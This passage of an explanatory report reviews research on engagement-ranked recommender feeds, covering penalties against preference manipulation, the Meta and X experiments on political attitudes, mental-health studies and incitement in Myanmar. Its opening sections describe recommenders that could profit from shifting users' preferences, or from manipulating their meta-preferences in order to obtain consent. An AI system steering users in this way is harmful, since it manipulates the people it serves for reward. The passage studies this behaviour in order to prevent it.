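The method is therefore safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions. But they also describe how stability can fail. The posts that most interest somebody with a particular world-view may be the ones that radicalise that person, so a recommender could do harm just by predicting interest well. The method is also hard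 to apply, because the calculation requires knowing how a user would have changed under different recommendations. Experiments generally can't reveal this over several steps, so the designers need to simulate the user.

### Penalties and the choice of a baseline

A designer can also penalise changes in users' preferences instead of removing the incentive to cause them. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2022 by adding two terms to the reward for engagement. One scores the items by the user's starting preferences. The other uses the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which they treat as an approximation of natural change. A recommender that moves users' preferences far from both receives a lower reward.

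In the simulation, training with these terms raised the long-horizon recommender's score on starting preferences from −0.08 to 6.21, and its score on random-feed preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which left it below that of the ordinary one-step recommender, although the researchers describe the loss as slight. The higher scores are unsurprising, since the system was trained on the new terms. The more useful result is that a neural network trained only on records of what users saw and chose could estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before anybody deployed it. This result came from simulated users, and the method required an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

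The penalty also needs a baseline, a set of preferences to compare with the user's, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. With a random feed, the user in the gossip example has an even chance of seeing gossip first. By the second item, the average chance of a click would be 0.55 for gossip and 0.30 for documentaries. The table adds the score for each baseline to the expected clicks, with equal weight.

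| Items shown | Expected clicks | Plus score by starting taste | Plus score by random-feed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, documentary | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Documentary, gossip | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.85 |
| Gossip, documentary | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Gossip, gossip | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.95 |

The recommender shows two documentaries if the baseline is the user's starting taste, but shows gossip twice if the baseline is the taste a random feed would produce. With both terms, as in Carroll and colleagues' version, the documentaries again score higher, 2.80 to 2.55, but different weights could change that.

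An instruction to "leave preferences alone" is hard to define for a recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence as a difference from what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but a recommender has no obvious way of doing nothing, because something has to appear at the top of the feed. Random and chronological feeds both change people, and so does a blank page, since they will spend the time on something else. People also may not have a settled preference to protect. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that using a recommender can help to form a preference, as when somebody discovers a kind of music through it.

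Optimising for people's starting preferences can also influence what they want. If somebody has recently come to believe in conspiracy theories and wants to see more of them, a system that treats this preference as permanent will keep supplying them, and may even steer the person back to them after a change of mind. Using the person's final preferences instead would reward the system for persuading people to approve of whatever it did.

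Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives of this sort in 2024. Each one either could reward undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious of their own proposals allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after the change, would consider the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In the conspiracy theory example, the person before conversion and the person afterwards would disagree, so the system can do nothing.

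*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a more flexible approach by limiting how far a system may move people from a baseline, both at each step and in total. This allows gradual change but restricts large or rapid shifts. The appropriate baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so someone still has to choose it, along with the two limits.

### Asking users how they want to change

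The gossip example would work the same way if the second kind of item were chess lessons, and many people would be glad to discover that they enjoy chess. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The system also has to know people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may like a film and wish they didn't, and one of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Meta-preferences are close to what the reflective self wants in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but they also cover who the user hopes to become.

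Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content but lets them decide whether to watch. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes. Someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether they had a lasting interest in them or had watched them by accident.

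The proposal is a short argument without an experiment, and it depends on predictions that researchers have tested mainly on simulated users. Few people would want to answer a question before every post, so in practice the questions would probably be about broad changes, such as whether someone wants to become more interested in politics.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise a more basic objection, which is that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then obtain their genuine consent to its other changes. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they leave open how easily a recommender could shift them. The risk would be greatest if the company also used consent as a reward, because the system would then be rewarded for influencing people's answers, just as it is for influencing their clicks.

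## Does engagement ranking change political attitudes?

Researchers have tested whether ranking changes real people's political attitudes by turning a platform's existing ranking on or off for randomly chosen users and surveying them some weeks later. Turning it off on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On X in 2023, turning it on moved some opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off had no detectable effect.

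### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

The 2020 experiments came from a partnership between Meta and 17 academics. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers.

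In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed and left others on the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). They had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so it covered the presidential election and the dispute over its result.

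People used the chronological feed less. On Facebook, participants who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those switched to the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth. Some of those switched spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, as Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

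The switch also changed what people saw. The table shows shares of the Facebook feed. The chronological figures in the first three rows are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Type of post | Usual ranking | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| From sources on the user's own political side | 53.7% | 48.1% |
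| From sources on the opposing side | 20.7% | 18.7% |

People whose feeds were in date order saw less abuse, as critics of engagement ranking would expect, but they also saw more political content and more posts from sources with a record of publishing falsehoods.

Guess and colleagues found that none of this had a statistically significant effect on affective polarisation (dislike of supporters of the opposing political party), disagreement over issues or political knowledge.

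Companion experiments changed other parts of the Facebook feed, with similar results. Removing reshared posts cut the political news people saw by more than half and reduced their knowledge of current events, but did not measurably change their attitudes. Showing people about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

In the newest paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested removing posts from repeat publishers of misinformation. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that nearly 16,000 users took part, and that exposure to these publishers fell by about 70% for the half whose feeds the researchers filtered. None of the ten outcomes measured on each platform, including belief in false claims,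 changed significantly. But the treatment removed only about 3 of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day.

### How large an effect could the surveys have missed?

The experiments with chronological order, reshares and like-minded sources could have missed effects on affective polarisation smaller than about 0.03 SD, according to a blog post by Cunningham (2023). On average, participants answered the survey after about a month and a half, halfway through the experiments. For comparison, affective polarisation in the United States rose by 1.1 SD over 40 years.

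But experiments on individuals miss much of the effect that ranking could have on a whole country. The participants had already used Facebook for years. Their friends stayed on the usual ranking, which still influenced what those friends read, wrote and shared. Cunningham estimates that the experiments reduced a participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by only 15%.

His rough guess is that social media's total effect on polarisation is 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. A measured effect of just under 0.03 SD would then imply a total effect of about 0.3 to 0.6 SD, a substantial part of the national rise. However, the experiments are also consistent with an effect of zero, in which case the estimated total would also be zero.

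Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan material, and other countries show no consistent rise. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't show how much of social media's contribution came from ranking.

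### Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta changed the ranking used as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the company had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported.

The public knows the details of only twelve of the "break glass" measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes them, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson co-wrote. Facebook demoted posts that its software classified as likely to be hate speech or incitement, by a percentage equal to the software's confidence score. It also demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, and publishers whose news it rated as poor. Facebook withdrew several of these measures before the experiment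 ended, then reinstated them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views dropped by about 24% after election day, 3 November. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed (the table gives the same gap relative to the ranked feed). If the emergency measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap would have been about 22% without them.

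This calculation is rough because election day came almost six weeks into the experiment, the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge in false claims about the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect. But the calculation suggests that Facebook's ordinary ranking also showed people less untrustworthy content than date order did, though by a smaller margin than Guess and colleagues reported.

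The measures' effect on the attitude results is less clear. If Facebook's ordinary ranking makes people more hostile, comparing date order with a calmer version of the ranking would hide some of that effect. The timing limits this objection, because the average survey response came in early November and most of the treatment up to then took place before election day. The objection would be stronger if Meta had introduced many of the measures earlier, but it hasn't published most of the dates.

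Jackson reports that the researchers stood by their process and results and said they had presented the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

The argument over Meta's role has continued. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who worked on the project, rejected the charge that it let industry partners control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* maintains that relying on platforms' own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but also described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

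### Switching the ranking on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment that did not need the platform's permission, because in 2023 X let users choose between an engagement-ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer.

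In all, 4,965 people completed the study. About 24% had been using the chronological feed and 76% the ranked one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. One compared chronological-feed users who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed in date order. The other compared ranked-feed users who switched to the chronological feed with those who kept the ranking. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

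| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

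The effects of switching engagement ranking on are statistically significant at the 5% level, except for the effect on following activists. None of the effects of switching it off is significant. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

The evidence is stronger when Gauthier and colleagues combine all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved this index 0.12 SD in the conservative direction, while switching it off moved it a statistically insignificant 0.02 SD in the same direction. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between these effects.

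The ranking did not detectably change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party, so the results from X and Facebook agree on affective polarisation. In the February 2023 Twitter audit, readers reported a slightly worse opinion of opponents, but this effect may have been too brief or too small to affect answers to general questions about the parties.

The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. However, the sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

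### Why switching off might not undo the effect

A browser extension collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News outlets' posts made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while activists' posts made up 27.3% and 21.5%.

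Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking had a lasting effect because it changed which accounts people followed. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, with no significant change for liberal ones. If their feeds had then been shown in chronological order, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had kept the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off again would therefore have left much of the new material in their feeds.

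Switch-off experiments could find so little because users keep following the accounts that ranking led them to. Imagine a user who has had a ranked feed for five years and follows 20 activists whom it recommended. Researchers switch this user to a feed in date order without recommendations, but the 20 activists' posts keep arriving. A similar user in the comparison group follows similar accounts and keeps the ranked feed. If those accounts shaped both users' opinions, a survey will find little difference between the two, however large the influence was. The experiment measures the effect of stopping ranking, which may be much smaller than the effect of starting it. Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds* reports a warning from researchers on the 2020 project that their results leave out the cumulative effects of years of use.

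The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to feeds, but participants chose whom to follow. Some may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already changed. The evidence on followed accounts comes only from the 2,387 participants who shared their account names.

A second difficulty is that the ranked feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen to switch to it. They were older and better educated on average, and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. Many chronological-feed users had probably used the ranked feed before, so switching it on may not have been their first exposure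 to it.

Gauthier and colleagues look for support in experiments where people left Facebook, but these experiments add little. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. They cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving reduced political polarisation, but Cunningham had already found that this result depended heavily on a question about what news people had seen. Without that question, the effect halved and was no longer significant, and neither of the experiment's two measures of affective polarisation had changed significantly. In a 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

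### Would the result on X apply to Facebook?

The findings from the two platforms are compatible, because switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on attitudes on either. It is still unknown what would happen if Facebook users who were used to date order switched to the ranking, and Gauthier and colleagues call for such evidence from other platforms.

Ranking would plausibly affect political attitudes less on Facebook than on X. About half the posts in X's ranked feed were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook. X's ranking also showed a larger share of political posts than date order did, while Facebook's showed a smaller share. Facebook users mostly saw posts from friends and from Pages and groups they had joined, so the ranking showed them fewer posts from strangers.

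The studies also differed in their timing and questions. Guess and colleagues surveyed people around a presidential election, when many had probably made up their minds. Gauthier and colleagues asked about the war in Ukraine and the investigations of Trump in a summer without a national election, and opinions on current events may be easier to change than party loyalty. X also had a new owner, Elon Musk, who had bought it more than six months before the experiment and publicly endorsed Trump about a year after it.

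### Was engagement the reason?

The experiment supports the claim that X's ranking changed political attitudes among active American users in 2023. It can't establish that optimising for engagement caused the change, because participants switched between whole feeds, which may also have differed in other rules that X applied.

Some of the evidence does point to engagement. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, and people who switched the ranking on used X more. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the ranking promoted highly engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in that period. If he is right, a system optimised for engagement could favour the left in another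 country or year.

But X could also have favoured conservative posts deliberately, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. In that case the change in opinion would be intended rather than a side effect. News outlets could also have lost ground either because their posts attract few replies or because a separate rule demotes them. Such rules can matter a lot. Facebook's emergency measures seem to have reduced untrustworthy news considerably, even though the feed still ranked posts by predicted engagement.

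An earlier study makes it less likely that Musk's politics explain everything. It found that the ranking Twitter introduced in 2016, long before he bought the company, already gave priority to right-wing content. However, the study did not test whether the ranking changed anyone's opinions, and two versions of a ranking can favour the same side for different reasons.

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to compare two rankings that choose from the same posts and differ only in how much weight they give to predicted engagement. Experiments with newly designed rankings come closer to this. In one, moving hostile political posts up or down within X's feed changed affective polarisation.

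## Does engagement ranking harm users' mental health?

Very few studies of mental health compare one ranking with another. The 2023 Twitter audit did, and readers felt sadder and more anxious after seeing the posts that engagement ranking had picked. These were momentary feelings, though, and don't show that the ranking causes depression. To study longer effects, researchers have mostly changed whether or how much people use an app, rather than how the app ranks posts.

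### Paying people to leave

The largest experiment was part of the same partnership with Meta that tested chronological feeds in 2020. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on one of the two platforms. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

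| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Daily time on the platform's app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | no clear change |
| Emotional state | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |

These improvements are small. Averaged over the three feelings and both platforms, they amount to about 4 people in 100 feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is 22% of what an average psychological treatment achieves, and the Instagram effect is 15%. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes in the wider project.

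The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives good support to the view that social media has little effect on the average adult's mood. Its sample was about 20 times larger than in any earlier experiment of this kind, and Meta could see who had actually stayed off its platforms. Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data with the non-experimental methods used in most of the literature, and the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. Both alarming and reassuring correlations therefore deserve less weight than they often get.

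A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If 6% of users improved by a full SD and nobody else changed, the average would still be 0.06 SD. In the experiment, the effects did not differ clearly between people who started in a better or a worse emotional state, so there is little sign of large effects concentrated among those who were already unhappy. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than any other group of Instagram users, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs confirming.

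The experiment provides much less evidence about ranking. People who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by engagement. If every such feed did the same harm, swapping one for another would have no effect. Participants also stayed off Instagram for only five weeks longer than the comparison group, while their friends remained on it. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part.

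Some evidence suggests that Facebook harmed students' mental health before it had a news feed to rank. It opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two and a half years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared colleges that had just received Facebook with colleges still waiting for it, and found that students' mental health worsened when it arrived. The method assumes that mental health at the two sets of colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. A critic on Columbia University's statistics blog, in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), finds this kind of assumption harder to believe when the groups start from different levels. If the result is right, the cause was something other than engagement ranking, perhaps unflattering comparisons with other students.

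### Use that people would rather cut

People can be in good spirits and still spend an hour a day on apps that they meant to spend on something else. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tries to measure how much app use is unintended in this way. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

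In 2020, researchers asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test whether use was habit-forming, they paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and by 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

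To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on their use, which took effect the next day. Participants weren't paid to use the tool, but 78% set limits that constrained them and continued to do so until the study ended. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks.

The researchers then estimated how much use would fall if self-control problems disappeared permanently. They assumed, cautiously, that the tool had removed these problems completely, which gives the 22-minute fall. But unplanned scrolling also strengthens the habit, so the habit would weaken without it. With this effect included, the model predicts that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

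The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as linear demand. It comes from volunteers at the start of the pandemic and counts everything they did in a web browser. The effect varied widely between participants. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%, according to a policy brief also called *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). These figures do not isolate the effect of the ranking.

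The overall well-being of the group paid to cut back rose by 0.09 SD, mainly because they were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. People can use an app more than they would like and still be better off with it than without it.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users stay away from a feed once a visit stops being worth it, which requires them to foresee how long they will be stuck there. This assumption looks reasonable on average, since participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%.

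### When Instagram started ranking

*The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of ranking itself. Instagram introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016. Mandile used a Dutch survey that questions the same people repeatedly to compare how mental health changed around that time among Instagram users and people who used only other platforms. The mental health of teenagers on Instagram worsened relative to the comparison group. She found no sign that these teenagers had merely become more willing to report problems, and her evidence suggests the cause was a feed that favoured posts that led users to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

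This is a more relevant comparison than leaving an app altogether, but the teenagers weren't randomly assigned to platforms. Instagram also launched Stories, its disappearing posts, in 2016, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of the two changes. A similar study of another platform's switch to engagement ranking would help, since the same coincidence is unlikely to occur twice.

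### Removing toxic posts

Engagement ranking showed Twitter users more anger and hostility than chronological order did. However, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding hostile posts worsened users' mental health, which suggests that hostility is not what makes feeds harmful.

The researchers' browser extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. For 60% of participants, it hid posts and comments that at least a third of readers would probably call toxic. For the others, it hid either nothing or a similar amount chosen at random. The researchers ran the experiment during the 2024 election campaign and again in 2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed a survey after six weeks.

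Toxic material made up 7.75% of what the comparison group saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw. Yet symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD in the filtered group relative to the comparison group, or 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding content at random had no such effect, so the harm doesn't seem to come simply from gaps in the feed.

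The researchers had reasons to expect either result. A feed without abuse might make the world look kinder, which should improve users' mood. But even a nasty argument is a sign that other people are around and care about the same things, so users might feel alone without it.

The researchers tested both ideas. To see whether the world looked kinder to participants, they asked them how often various kinds of discrimination happen and how much of a bonus strangers had given to charity. The answers hardly changed, but loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. That estimate uses only 342 responses, presumably from 171 people, because only participants in the second round answered the loneliness questions both before and after the six weeks. When the researchers added later answers from the first round, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD.

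Other comparisons fit the loneliness explanation. Symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds held more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and hardly at all among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. The filter also often hid political posts from people on the user's own side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the user's party, 11% favoured the other party, and the rest were unclear.

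The filter's effect of 0.15 SD is surprisingly large. It is two and a half times the benefit of leaving Facebook, even though the filter removed less than a tenth of what people saw. Given the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. The toxicity filter tested in 2022 produced no significant change in well-being. Researchers should repeat the newer experiment before a platform relies on its result.

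The filter also differs from a change in ranking because it hid quarrels from each participant but not from their friends. If a platform moved toxic posts down for everybody, people might write fewer of them and talk about something else, and nobody would be left out. The experiment casts doubt on the idea that toxic posts explain the harm social media does to the people who read them, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking is good for anyone.

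### Feeds that keep returning to one subject

The effect of a post may also depend on how many similar ones came before it. Someone who feels low may linger over a sad video and start a feedback loop that brings more of them. The sequence can be bad for the viewer even if no single video breaks a rule.

Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people with eating disorders* describes interviews with 31 British adults who had a current or past eating disorder. Many had looked for help with recovery but ended up watching one weight-loss video after another. One said that "you move on to the next video and it's the same again". They also kept seeing advertisements for diets and fitness. Recommenders may not distinguish an interest in recovery from an interest in losing weight.

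Interviews can't show how common this is, or how much of it resulted from the participants' own searches. Auditors therefore use sock puppet accounts, as researchers did on YouTube. They give each account an age and some viewing history, then count how many of its recommendations deal with a harmful subject.

*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) draws on 396 such profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, which posed as 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds or 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health. Comparing the two groups of 16-year-olds helps show whether a platform responds to signs of distress. However, the study collected only 20 recommendations per profile, which may be too few to detect a feed that narrows over several evenings. *AutoLike* (2025) automates the interactions on TikTok, and *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026)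 compares age groups across countries, using AI models to judge the videos.

Claims that a feed fills with dark videos within a given number of minutes need careful reading, because the speed depends on how the auditors' simulated viewer behaves. A program that watches every sad video to the end and skips the rest gives the recommender a much clearer signal than a teenager who also likes football and cats. Such a test probably shows how fast a feed can narrow, not how fast it usually does. The result also depends on whether the auditors classify a video about surviving depression as harmful.

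Audits are hard to check as well. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental health recommendations, reports only aggregate patterns and doesn't release the videos, detailed logs or code. There may be good reasons not to circulate such videos, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis. The paper cites *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, whose subtitle warns of "poor reproducibility and short-term validity". No audit of this kind can measure harm, because no real user watches the videos.

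### Why viewing time can't reveal compulsion

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that session length can't distinguish enjoyment from compulsion. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more use. To apply this test, a platform needs some record of what people wanted beforehand.

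In the survey, more than 70% of participants often or always checked their phones on waking, and more than a third used them for longer than they intended. Others reported losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. An app can record rough equivalents of these behaviours, such as use at 3 a.m., dozens of openings a day, or an account deleted and restored in the same week.

Most of these signals are ambiguous. Someone using a phone at three in the morning may be a nurse on night shifts, and a habit that 70% of people share can't be used to identify the few in trouble. A limit that a user sets and then overrides is more informative, because it records both the intention and the failure to keep it. In the limits experiment, some participants could override at once, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes. Those who still want more time after waiting are probably acting less on impulse.

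Researchers would still have to check whether any of these signals predicts how people feel months later. The signals could also suffer from Goodhart's law, since a company that had to reduce the number of limits that users override could hide the tool for setting limits.

### Teenagers and people who are already unwell

The experiments on digital addiction and on leaving Facebook and Instagram excluded under-18s, the group parents and courts worry about most. Allcott and colleagues think younger people may form habits more easily and notice their own lapses less, which would make the adult figures too low for them. They add that the young may gain more from social media. The effects of their two treatments were similar among participants under 30, but those participants were 24 on average.

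For teenagers, Mandile's study is some of the most direct evidence on ranking, while other research compares apps. The researcher Amber van der Wal told the University of Amsterdam's magazine Folia that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects on well-being, self-confidence and close friendships for a large group of teenagers. WhatsApp brought 77% of them closer to their friends, and Snapchat 71.5%. We would expect this pattern if recommended videos did more harm than messages from friends. But the apps differ in many other ways, and Tech Policy Press' *researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* points out that such research is descriptive and can't establish causes.

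Evidence on people who are already unwell is just as limited. Leaving Facebook or Instagram did not clearly help unhappy adults more than others. In the toxicity experiment, the filter's effect was 0.05 SD among people with the fewest initial symptoms and 0.22 SD among those with the most, but the difference could be due to chance. Both studies grouped participants by questionnaire scores, and neither was designed to study people with a diagnosed eating disorder or a history of self-harm, who may be too few to affect an average.

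## Who is affected besides the user?

Even if a recommender could predict exactly how satisfied each user would be with each post, on reflection and in the long run, a reward based only on that satisfaction would leave out the post's effects on everyone except the person viewing it. For example, a false rumour about a shopkeeper might give 1,000 readers 1 point of satisfaction each, while the shopkeeper, who has no account, loses the equivalent of 5,000 points when customers stay away. The recommender would promote the rumour because it adds 1,000 points to the reward, even though it does 4,000 points of net harm.

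Economists call the shopkeeper's loss an externality, an effect on somebody outside the exchange that produced it. Giving the shopkeeper an account and a satisfaction survey wouldn't help, because the harm doesn't come from anything in the shopkeeper's own feed. Externalities can also be good, as when somebody learns first aid from a video and later saves a stranger.

### Incitement on Facebook in Myanmar

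In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in northern Rakhine State. They killed thousands of people, burned down hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A year later, a UN fact-finding mission reported that social media had played a significant role. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet (Euronews, 2018).

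A Facebook post accused a human rights defender of cooperating with the mission and called him a traitor, and people commented that somebody should kill him. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times. The mission reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rules. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the mission turned to a contact at the company, but at least 16 copies were still circulating months after that. Neighbours and taxi drivers warned the man that they had seen his photo, so closing his own account would not have made him any safer.

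Facebook could have contributed to such harm through poor moderation, meaning it failed to remove posts that broke its rules, or through ranking that showed the posts to more people. The evidence on moderation is much better.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) lists warnings that activists and researchers gave Facebook every year from 2012 to 2017, some of them in person at its Californian headquarters. In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar. The company later accepted much of this criticism. Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, wrote on its behalf that it hadn't been doing enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 military officials and organisations, and in the third quarter of that year it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar,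 according to Facebook (2018).

It is hard to judge from such counts how much hate speech remained. In 2020 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook itself found about 94% of the hate speech it took down. A year earlier, an employee had estimated in an internal document that the company acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be right, because the first leaves out the hate speech that Facebook missed.

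Facebook also commissioned the consultancy BSR to produce a *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR consulted about 60 people affected by or concerned with Facebook's role in Myanmar. Many of them valued what the platform had done for free expression, and some activists who wanted the hatred removed also wanted Facebook to succeed there. BSR concluded that people had used Facebook to incite violence, although the relationship between posts and harm offline was "not fully understood". Most of its advice on harmful posts concerned enforcing Facebook's rules. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) complained that BSR's assessment sidestepped difficult questions that the UN mission had raised.

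Neither the mission nor BSR examined the ranking. Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, told Amnesty International that it had no information at the time about how Facebook's algorithms worked. Amnesty therefore tried to examine the ranking itself. It concluded that the ranking had actively promoted incitement, and that better moderation alone would therefore probably not have been enough.

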